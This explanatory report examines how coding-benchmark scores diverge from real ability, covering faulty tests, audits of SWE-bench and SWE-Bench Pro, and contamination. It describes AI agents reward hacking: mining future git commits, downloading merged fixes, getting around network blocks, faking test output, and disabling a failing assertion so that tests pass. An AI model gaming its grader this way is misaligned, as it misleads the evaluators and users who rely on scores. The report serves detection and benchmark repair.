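# Coding benchmark scores and what users receive: how the gap arises, and how to detect and close it

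## How a coding benchmark turns work into a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks and software that grades the answers. Researchers, AI companies and their customers use benchmarks to compare how well AI systems write software. Most of these systems are now agents, which are language models that open files, run commands and edit code over many steps before submitting a result. The grading software usually marks each task as a pass or a fail, and the published score is the percentage of tasks passed.

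A run can follow every rule of the benchmark and still produce a misleading score, because a pass means only that certain tests succeeded. The agent may have copied the answer from the internet, or the tests may have been too weak to catch a mistake. Following one task through the process helps show where these problems can occur.

### One task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the now common design in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (code changes that developers propose for review) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source code. They selected the merged pull requests that resolved an issue (a written bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing.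 Each of the 2,294 remaining tasks has a problem in a user's words, a fix that the developers accepted, and tests that distinguish the code before the fix from the code after it, all taken from the project's own history.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with the same design. The task is to add a feature to vuls, a program that scans computers for known security flaws, so that it lists the applications installed on a Mac. The agent receives a written instruction and the repository as it stood before the developers added that feature. In the original SWE-bench, the instruction is the text of the issue, which averages 195 words. SWE-Bench Pro adds written requirements and a description of any new interfaces the code must provide.

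The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated container that holds the repository and the software needed to run it. A scaffold, the program around the model, gives the model tools and passes its commands to the sandbox. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research institute Epoch AI, documents the institute's own runs. Its scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, receives the output and takes the next. The model has a tool for shell commands and others for editing files. The container has no network access, and the setup removes any git history (the project's log of changes) from after the issue, which contains the human fix. The full record of the agent's steps, commands and outputs is the transcript, which many papers call a trajectory.

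When the agent stops, its work is a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The verifier, the component that runs the tests and determines pass or fail, then adds hidden tests that the agent is not meant to see. One hidden test for vuls gives the scanner an application at /System/Applications/Sample.app whose name it cannot read, and passes only if the result is "Sample". The verifier uses two lists of tests: fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code, and pass-to-pass tests, which already pass on it. If any listed test fails on the new code, the whole task fails.

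Jimenez and colleagues report that SWE-bench tasks have a median of 51 tests checking that the old behaviour still works. Only 40% of the tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in the other 60% the new behaviour has to pass only one test.

The pass rate is the number of tasks passed divided by the number attempted. Evaluators don't always attempt the same number of tasks from a benchmark. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because 16 do not run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. The effect on the score is usually small. Leaving out the 16 tasks Epoch excludes, for example, would change GPT-5 Mini's score by a tenth of a percentage point.

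The choice of scaffold can matter far more. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, got 33% from DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with their own tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Dan and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect across three scaffolds, with the scores of two open-weight models varying by less than two points and those of a third by 7.5. This may be because newer models depend less on their tools, or because the first two models already passed about 96% of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help. Either way, a score reflects the model, scaffold and run settings together.

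### The reference implementation and the reference solution

The harness is all the software that sets up each task, runs the agent, grades the result and computes the score. A benchmark's reference implementation is its authors' official version of the harness, with the rules for using it. Each task also has its own reference solution, sometimes called a gold patch. This is the known correct answer to the task, usually the fix that the project's developers merged.

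Benchmark authors use the reference solutions to check the harness. Dan and colleagues confirmed that on all 642 tasks of their revised benchmark, the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails. This check is necessary but weak, because it covers only those two patches for each task. In the vuls task, the reference solution strips the ending ".app" from the name, but the original instruction never mentioned this and told the agent to preserve names exactly as returned. Agents that followed the instruction produced "Sample.app" and failed. The reference solution had always passed, but no agent run did until engineers rewrote the instruction.

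Compliance with the reference implementation is also weak evidence, because an agent can reach the reference solution without anyone tampering with the harness. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) describe the transcript of a SWE-Bench Pro run in which the agent searched the git history included in the benchmark's task environment, found the developers' fix and displayed it in full.

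### What a user wants beyond a pass

The person who files an issue wants the program to behave correctly on any input, but hidden tests check only a few. A task from flipt, another project in SWE-Bench Pro, calls for a new cache layer, which stores results for reuse. According to Dan and colleagues, its tests exercised only the error cases, so a read function that always reported failure and a write function that did nothing would have passed. Held-out tests can catch such code. These are extra tests of the same specification, kept from the agent, that check whether the code works beyond the tests the agent saw.

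Users also want everything else in the program to keep working. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the developers changed. Brand and Denain point to work by Wang and colleagues, who ran whole test suites and found that some model-written patches broke behaviour elsewhere. Even a project's whole suite doesn't cover everything, so a patch can introduce a bug that no existing test would reveal.

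Ordinary tests also do not measure how easy code is to read and maintain. A patch can pass every test while duplicating functions the project already has or ignoring its conventions. *TestJack* (2026), a system for auditing coding benchmarks, instructs its audit agent to treat the verifier's approval as only a starting hypothesis and to determine whether the code is correct and of good quality or merely passes the official evaluator.

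### Four sources of divergence

Four things drive a score away from what a user would take it to mean.

A faulty task can make correct work fail, as in the vuls case, or let empty work pass, as it would have in the flipt case. Both kinds of fault are common enough that Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

The agent may copy the answer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in its own evaluation logs that OpenAI's o3 model had downloaded newer versions of the libraries it was supposed to fix, which CAISI calls solution contamination. More broadly, contamination is any exposure of a model to a task's answer, whether in training or while the benchmark runs. A harness can restrict the agent's network access with a blocklist, which blocks only the listed sites, or an allowlist, which blocks all other sites. Neither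 removes an answer that the model memorised in training.

The agent may deceive the grader. Dan and colleagues report that on the original SWE-Bench Pro harness, a script can receive full credit without changing the source code by replacing the Python program with one that prints the word PASSED. An exploit is any way to gain credit from the harness without doing the intended task, including copying the answer. Reward hacking is when an agent uses an exploit to raise its score, or its reward in training.

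Finally, code can pass an intact grader and still be wrong or unwanted. CAISI found that o4-mini handled a failing assertion, a line that stops the program when something is wrong, by disabling it, so the tests passed but the underlying bug remained. CAISI groups this with attacks on the scoring system as "grader gaming", which reasonably describes the result, but the two problems need different remedies. Running the tests in a clean container defeats a fake Python program but does nothing about a disabled assertion.

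How much each source matters depends on whether someone wants a working fix or a measure of the agent's ability. A copied fix is usually good code, so it would serve the person who filed the issue, but it is poor evidence of what the agent can do on a problem nobody has solved yet. If the agent writes its own patch and breaks another feature, the patch is better evidence of its ability but would serve that person poorly.

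### Earned and unearned passes

An unearned pass is one that does not reflect a real solution to the intended task, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. The integrity gap is the share of all passes that are unearned. As a hypothetical example, suppose two agents attempt the same 200 tasks and a reviewer checks every pass.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported passes | 120 (60%) | 104 (52%) |
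| Copied the answer | 16 | 1 |
| Deceived the grader | 2 | 0 |
| Passed with code that does not do the task | 12 | 3 |
| Earned passes | 90 (45%) | 100 (50%) |
| Integrity gap | 30 of 120 (25%) | 4 of 104 (about 4%) |

Agent A leads by eight points on the reported score but trails by five on earned passes. The gap is a share of passes, not of tasks, so the earned pass rate is the reported rate multiplied by one minus the gap. For agent A, that is 60% × (1 − 0.25) = 45%.

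Agent A might score higher than that 45% if the answers were out of reach, since it might solve some of the 16 copied tasks honestly. The gap counts only passes, so it would not change if faulty tests had rejected ten correct patches among agent A's 80 failures. It also leaves out working code that a maintainer would refuse to merge, because that code counts as earned.

This definition comes from Luo and colleagues, who examined 3,810 passes from five agent benchmarks. They treat a pass as legitimate unless there is evidence against it, and call an unearned pass a "violation" only if it shows a concrete exploit, intent, and a bearing on the grade. For example, one agent wrote seven requested tests but put them in the wrong file, so its pass was unearned but not a violation. Their headline figures count only violations. On SWE-Bench Pro, they found violations in 36 of the 49 tasks that Anthropic's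 Claude Fable 5 had passed, 4 of the 36 passed by the later Fable 5.1, and none of the 96 passed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The first of those figures covers only the 49 tasks that every model in the comparison had passed, and one violating attempt is enough to mark a task. Reading it as an integrity gap of 73% and lowering Fable 5's published score to match would therefore be a mistake. Access to the network and to git history also differed between runs, so configuration, as well as the models, may have contributed to the fall to zero.

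### The benchmarks and where they stand

When SWE-bench appeared in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of its tasks. Many tasks turned out to be unfair, so in August 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, which superseded the original set. It contains 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for clear descriptions and suitable tests. According to annotators' estimates collected by Brand and Denain, an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about nine in ten of these tasks. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

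SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful test of the best models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, citing growing contamination as one reason, and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed".

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, drawn from 11 repositories in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. OpenAI reports that frontier pass rates on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Its own audit then cast doubt on many of those tasks, and the repaired version of October 2026 keeps 642. On that version, Dan and colleagues measured 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 and at least 87% for each of the ten other systems they ran. They say small differences at the top no longer reflect capability. The set remains useful for comparing cheaper systems, and on a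 harder subset of 51 tasks, the same systems scored from 52.9% to 98.0%.

The other three benchmarks don't follow the issue-and-fix pattern. In Terminal-Bench, agents carry out realistic tasks at a command line. Version 2.1 was in use in 2026. Luo and colleagues found violations in 10 of 78 passed tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and in none of 68 for GPT-6 Astra. In KernelBench, the agent writes GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips, and speed counts as well as correctness. The same paper cites a project in which attacks on KernelBench succeeded 62% of the time before its verifier was hardened and never afterwards. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it.

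### A precedent from processor testing

This problem predates AI agents. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit consortium, publishes SPEC CPU 2017, which times how fast a computer runs a set of real programs after the tester has compiled them. By the end of January 2024, SPEC had attached a ruling to results that used certain versions of Intel's compiler, including a Dell server result published in April 2023 (SPEC, 2023). SPEC ruled that the compiler sped up one of the programs through a narrowly applicable transformation that used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* counted more than 2,500 affected results and estimated the gain in single-digit percentages; TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* counted more than 2,600. SPEC did not allege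 that the programs produced wrong output. It objected because its run rules require a performance method to benefit a class of programs larger than the benchmark itself (SPEC, 2020). SPEC left the old results in its database with the note attached and refused to publish new ones that used the optimization. The rules for the successor suite, SPEC CPU 2026, go further and ban what SPEC calls "benchmark specials". A vendor can clear a disputed optimization by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75%.

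## Checking the tasks and their tests

Anyone who runs a coding benchmark should check its tasks first, because honest work on a faulty task can get the wrong grade. Dan and colleagues define a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A test suite can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one even when the agent doesn't cheat. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, describes a task from TAU-bench, another agent benchmark, that asks the agent to cancel and refund a ticket. The ticket is non-refundable, so the right response is to refuse, but an agent that does nothing also passes.

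### How each error moves the score

Rejecting correct work lowers the score and accepting wrong work raises it. Suppose an agent correctly solves a share *p* of the tasks. The tests wrongly reject a share *r* of its correct solutions and wrongly accept a share *a* of its wrong ones. The reported pass rate is then

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

In a hypothetical benchmark, the tests wrongly reject 10% of correct solutions and wrongly accept 10% of incorrect ones. An agent that really solves 30% of the tasks scores 34%, while one that solves 90% scores 82%. The tests overstate the weak agent's score, understate the strong agent's, and shrink the difference between them from 60 points to 48. Even a perfect agent would score only 90%. As agents improve, wrong rejections affect scores more and wrong acceptances affect them less, because more of the solutions are correct.

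In practice, the error rates also differ between agents, because one may guess a function name that the tests require while another may not.

### OpenAI's two audits

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Progress on the benchmark later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. In an audit published in February 2026, it examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

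In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow because they enforced code details that the description never mentioned. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a new function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In 26 tasks the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

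The 59.4% figure applies only to these 138 difficult tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up at least 16.4% of all 500, since the audit did not cover the other 362. Choosing tasks that a model often failed was a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but not tests that accept wrong work.

The 82 faulty tasks would cap scores at 83.6% if no model could pass them, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these, from Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. An unfair test can therefore favour a model trained on the answer over one that works only from the description.

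OpenAI's second audit covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, the company describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and selected 286 tasks for closer review. Two reviews of those tasks then ran in parallel:

- AI agents inspected each repository and ran its tests, repeating the work several times, before a researcher made the final judgement. This review flagged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
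- Five experienced engineers assessed each task, forming a view from the instruction, tests and reference solution before they consulted the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its five-month-old recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents, so an audit by agents alone may miss many of these cases.

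In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, outsiders can't recalculate an old score with the broken tasks removed. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score for any part of a benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

### How often weak tests accept wrong code

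Finding wrong acceptances requires examining the patches that passed. In *SWE-Bench+*, an early example of this work, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) manually checked the fixes from an agent built on GPT-4. They judged 12.5% of its fixes on SWE-bench Verified incorrect and another 9.8% incomplete.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied passing patches from three later agents. When they ran all of each project's test files, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the reference solution, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Because a difference is not always a mistake, they examined 77 of these patches by hand and were certain that 28.6% were wrong. Extrapolating from that sample, they estimated that about 11% of all passes were incorrect, which inflated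 the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

One of the wrong patches was meant to fix a bug in SymPy, which reported an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The bug appeared only when automatic evaluation was switched off. The agent's patch disabled the check in that mode, which removed the false error but also let SymPy accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

Faults also occur in the code that reads the test results. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests and 271 with errors in their recorded test lists. In one Django task, a log entry ran over two lines, and the harness recorded "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Correcting both kinds of fault changed the rank of 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries.

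In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher rate of wrong passes. They had a language model write plausible but incorrect variants of each reference solution, then added tests to catch the variants that passed the existing tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. But when the researchers inspected their new tests, they found that those for 53 tasks required details specific to the reference solution. They corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the figure to 15.2%.

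*TestJack* sets a stricter standard of evidence, counting a new test against a patch only if the test checks something the instruction requires, the reference solution passes it, the patch fails it, and a second AI agent agrees that it is fair. By this standard, 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes on SWE-bench Verified were wrong, and removing them lowers its score from 80.5% to 74.4%. On SWE-Bench Pro, 29.2% of its passes were wrong, and removing them lowers its score from 51.4% to 36.4%.

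Estimates of the share of SWE-bench Verified passes that are wrong run from about 8% to 20%, partly because the studies examined different agents. The lower figures are better supported, since a patch that differs from the reference solution may still do what the user asked. The lowered scores don't estimate true ability, because the researchers subtracted wrong passes without adding back correct work that the tests had rejected. On SWE-Bench Pro, adding that work back could raise scores substantially.

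### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues dealt with both errors when they produced SWE-Bench Pro V2. After two earlier rounds of repairs, they ran two audits. In the first, an AI agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution without running any code, and a person reviewed the results. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four agent setups attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed. Together, the audits flagged 200 tasks, which is by coincidence the same number as in OpenAI's agent review.

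Twenty-three contracted engineers then spent 404 hours, about two per task, deciding whether each flag was justified. Of the 200 flagged tasks, 68 were repaired, 43 stayed as they were and 89 were unusable. Including repairs elsewhere in the set, the changes affected 480 of the 731 tasks. The researchers counted each task once, under the fault that its main edit addressed.

| Fault | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
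|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
| Grading setup or container decides the result | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away details of the tests or solution | Task becomes easier | 18 | 4 |
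| Miscellaneous | Varies | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **391** | **89** |

The problems in the first three rows, which make correct work fail, account for 403 of the 480 tasks. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files. Many of these edits made the harness run only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole suite, which had sometimes run out of time or memory. A correct patch could often have passed before the change, so the repairs do not mean that two-thirds of the benchmark's grades were wrong.

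In the vuls task, agents returned "Sample.app" but the hidden test expected "Sample", a requirement the instruction hadn't stated. The engineers' rule was that the instruction must state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, without revealing how the code achieves it. They left the test unchanged and told agents to use the name of the application's folder "with its .app extension removed". All five systems then passed.

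An engineer who already knows the answer can overlook what an instruction leaves out. Dan and colleagues therefore gave each edited instruction to a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the edit only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This blind re-implementation is good evidence that a competent person can pass the tests using the instruction alone, though it tries only one solution per task. It also can't reveal tests that are too weak, because correct code passes those too.

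The flipt cache task had that weakness, since fake read and write functions would have passed its tests. A test that stored a value and read it back would have exposed them. But the engineers had chosen not to write new tests, and a clearer instruction would not have helped, so they discarded the task.

### Why scores rose after the repair

Claude Opus 5 passed 638 of V2's 642 tasks (99.4%). The best pass rate OpenAI had reported on the old set was 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks. Discarding bad tasks can explain only part of the difference, because even if the model with that score had failed all 89 discarded tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to 91.4%. The rest must come from the repairs and from differences between the models and setups.

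Some repairs change the grade that the same patch receives. In another flipt task, every correct solution had to update a sample configuration file, which the hidden tests also modified. The old verifier could not apply its own changes on top of the agent's, so it reported a failure. Such conflicts caused 44 failed runs across Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on the old benchmark and none on the new one.

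Repairing a task's instructions changes what the agent builds. Dan and colleagues examined 27 such repairs and found that every earlier setup had failed 18 of the tasks. All the frontier systems now solve 15. V2 also cuts off network access while the agent works, which pushes scores down by preventing agents from downloading the answer.

A score this close to 100% is good evidence that few of the remaining tasks have tests that reject correct work. It does not show that the tests catch wrong work, or that the models' training data excluded these public fixes.

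### What a nearly saturated benchmark can still measure

The top V2 scores are too close to rank. The 95% confidence intervals for Opus 5 (98.4% to 99.8%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (98.0% to 99.6%) overlap. The subset of 51 harder tasks can still show differences that are hard to see in the full set. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tie on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solves 30. A task qualified for this subset only if at least two of five model families had failed it, so scores on the subset are useful for comparing systems but are weak evidence of how well agents handle typical work.

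The cost of running a model can differ even when its accuracy barely does. The open-weight model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, but its scores differed by only 1.5 points. A company can also use a nearly saturated benchmark as a regression test for its own agent. If the agent fails a task that every recent system solves, something in the product has probably broken.

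*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case using CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Transcripts from strong agents revealed 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts to the answer, which weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose. After the researchers corrected the benchmark, the best system still scored 100%, but GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. In repeated runs of five models, the agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%.

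### Edit the instruction, edit the tests or discard the task

Editing the instruction changes what the agent has to do, even though the grading standard stays the same. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) distinguishes solving an original issue from solving a curated specification, and recommends reporting the source and date of any added requirements. An agent that does well with detailed requirements may do worse with the brief request a user would write. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark, cites a 6,008-character SWE-Bench Pro instruction as an example of over-specification. Its own tasks use shorter, more natural requests, and an AI agent follows expert-designed recipes to write tests that fit each submitted solution. This avoids penalising an agent for choosing a different function name, but it makes the grade depend on newly written tests, which can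 contain mistakes.

A task like the flipt cache can be kept only with better tests, but new tests can reject valid alternatives, as they did in the 53 over-strict SWE-ABS tasks. Loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures, as Dan and colleagues point out. Writing all the tests from scratch does not guarantee reliable results either. DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, uses only tests written from scratch, and *TestJack* still rejected 43.5% of the passes it examined there.

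Discarding a task introduces no new mistakes, but it shrinks the benchmark and can skew it. V2 lost 12% of its tasks, including 33 of the 34 that Dan and colleagues classed as having insufficient tests. If such faults are more common in features that are hard to test, the remaining tasks will under-represent those features.

If the tests require behaviour that a user would notice but the instruction omits, the instruction should state it. If the tests depend on how the reference solution is written, discarding the task is safer, because stating the requirement would give away the answer. Weak tests are worth strengthening when reviewers have time to check that the new ones accept other correct solutions. After any of these changes, the benchmark needs a new version number, because scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

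*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) suggests sorting doubtful cases by asking whether a competent developer who had read only the prompt could reliably write a passing solution. AI models can make the first pass cheaply. BenchGuard, an auditing tool described in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), checked 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15, and on one set of tasks it matched 83.3% of the problems that experts had identified. People still need to review the results; the V2 engineers rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks.

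Benchmark developers can also test for both errors before release by grading patches whose correct result they already know. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks in which the reference solution must earn full marks, while the untouched repository and a change with no effect must each earn zero. Nearly half the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly. A lazy patch containing the two fake cache functions would have exposed the fault in the flipt task, and a patch that followed the original instruction and returned "Sample.app" would have exposed the fault in the vuls task.

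## How agents copy the published fix

A task with a clear instruction and sound tests can still give a misleading result, because its answer may be public. Every SWE-bench-style task comes from a merged fix, so later versions of the project contain the answer. An agent that gets access to one of those versions can copy the fix without working out what was wrong.

### Where the answers are

The closest copy of the fix is often inside the task's own container. To build a task, benchmark authors download the project with its git history and set the files back to the version before the fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a technical note from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the original SWE-Bench Pro setup did nothing more. Git therefore still stored commits made after the fix. An agent could search those commits, and the branches and tags that point to them, for words from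 the issue.

Deleting the later history does not always remove the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper about training agents, describes models that copied the missing code from a build folder or from a second source directory in the same container.

An agent with network access can also open the merged pull request on GitHub or download the current version of the file it has to fix. Or it can fetch a newer release of the library from a package registry, a site from which developers install software. The o3 downloads that CAISI found were of this kind, and they led to passes on 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

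Some sites host the benchmark itself, including its hidden tests and reference solutions. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reports that Scale AI found models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. When Scale blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance dropped by about 15%.

A company that builds a benchmark from its own merged work has the same problem if its agents can reach the code host. Superconductor, a software company, built such a benchmark and found 12 runs in which agents had searched for the original pull request.

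### The SWE-bench leak and IQuest-Coder

The leak in the task containers became widely known in September 2025, when users reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents were reading future commits. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) traces later reports of the same exploit on SWE-Bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The SWE-bench team had believed its setup already hid the later history. It said the leak affected only a tiny fraction of runs, though it had made only a quick search.

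CAISI's logs fit that estimate for the models of the time. Its researchers found cases where Claude Opus 4 had opened later commits, but none where it had opened the fix for its own task.

The SWE-bench team then removed the later history from its images, the packaged files from which each container starts. Anyone who had already downloaded the old images still had the leak, including the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-weight model with 40 billion parameters. They announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified and published their transcripts, which let outsiders see what the model had done. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the model's correct answers came from the commit history.

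The developers reran the benchmark in the official environment and got 76.2%, according to aicybr's review *IQuest-Coder-V1*. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) lists 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 76.3% for GPT-5.1, both much larger systems. The original score would have put IQuest-Coder ahead of every model in the table, but the corrected score puts it about level with GPT-5.1.

### Poolside's training run

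Copying is harder to contain when it happens in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the model is rewarded for passing and can find the answer, it learns to look for answers.

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, saw this with its model Laguna M.1. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, reports that the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by about 20 points over one weekend to roughly 64%, enough to top the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks did not jump. The cause was again later git history left in the task images.

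After removing the later history, the team reviewed more transcripts and found that agents had tried to download the project from GitHub instead. When the team tried blocking GitHub, agents turned to package registries, web archives and Bitbucket, another code host. Some of these attempts failed. Adams and colleagues conclude that no change to a benchmark can fully solve the problem while agents have network access, because some copy of the answer will always be online.

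They also checked other benchmarks for the original leak and found it in Multi-SWE-bench. SWE-PolyBench's published images had been fixed, but the code that builds them had not, so anyone who built their own images would bring the leak back. SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, no longer had the extra branches but still had tags that could lead to the answer.

### Cursor's audit of 731 transcripts

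The most detailed measurement of copying comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains its own model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an AI auditor that read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, one for each public task. The model ran at its highest effort setting, "max". The auditor saw the task description and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer.

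Among the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix. The two most common methods were:

- Upstream lookup, in 57% of all transcripts. The agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word.
- History mining, in 9% of all transcripts. The agent found the future commit in the git history supplied with the task and extracted the patch. Cursor's images predated the SWE-bench team's repair.

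A few agents also found the hidden tests. One came across a copy of SWE-bench that included both the tests and the reference solution. Another obtained the test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its code.

Sometimes software in the container showed that a fix already existed. One task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the container's copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and started searching for the fix.

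Cursor then reran the benchmarks in a stricter harness, which hid the git history and blocked most network access. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Jain also gives results for 18 model settings on SWE-bench Multilingual, including these:

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall in points |
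|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (medium) | 81.87% | 77.84% | 4.0 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Stricter conditions changed the ranking as well as the scores. Among the 18 settings, Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth. A buyer who compared the two by their standard scores would have picked the one that did worse without access to the answers.

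Cursor competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, but it reported the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro for its own model, which makes the results more credible. The exact figures are less certain, because Jain does not report how often the auditor was wrong and notes that the results depend on the prompt. Agents tried to copy more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

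### Why a copied pass does not prove inability

When Cursor blocked copying, Opus 4.8 lost far fewer passes than it had gained with copied fixes. It had scored 87.1% on 731 tasks, or about 637 passes, and had copied the fix in 63% of those, or about 401. With copying blocked in the strict harness, it passed about 534 tasks, only 103 fewer than before. Subtracting every copied pass would have left about 236, for a score of 32%.

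The model must therefore have solved many of the copied tasks by itself. If the audited transcripts are the ones behind the 87.1%, the standard run had 401 passes with copying, 236 passes without it, and 94 failures. Even if the model had passed all 330 of the other tasks in the strict harness, its remaining 204 passes there would have to come from the 401 copied tasks, or about half of them. If its results on the other tasks stayed the same, it solved about three quarters of the copied tasks.

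Similarly, a quarter of IQuest-Coder's first score is about 20 points, but the correction lowered the score by only about 5 points.

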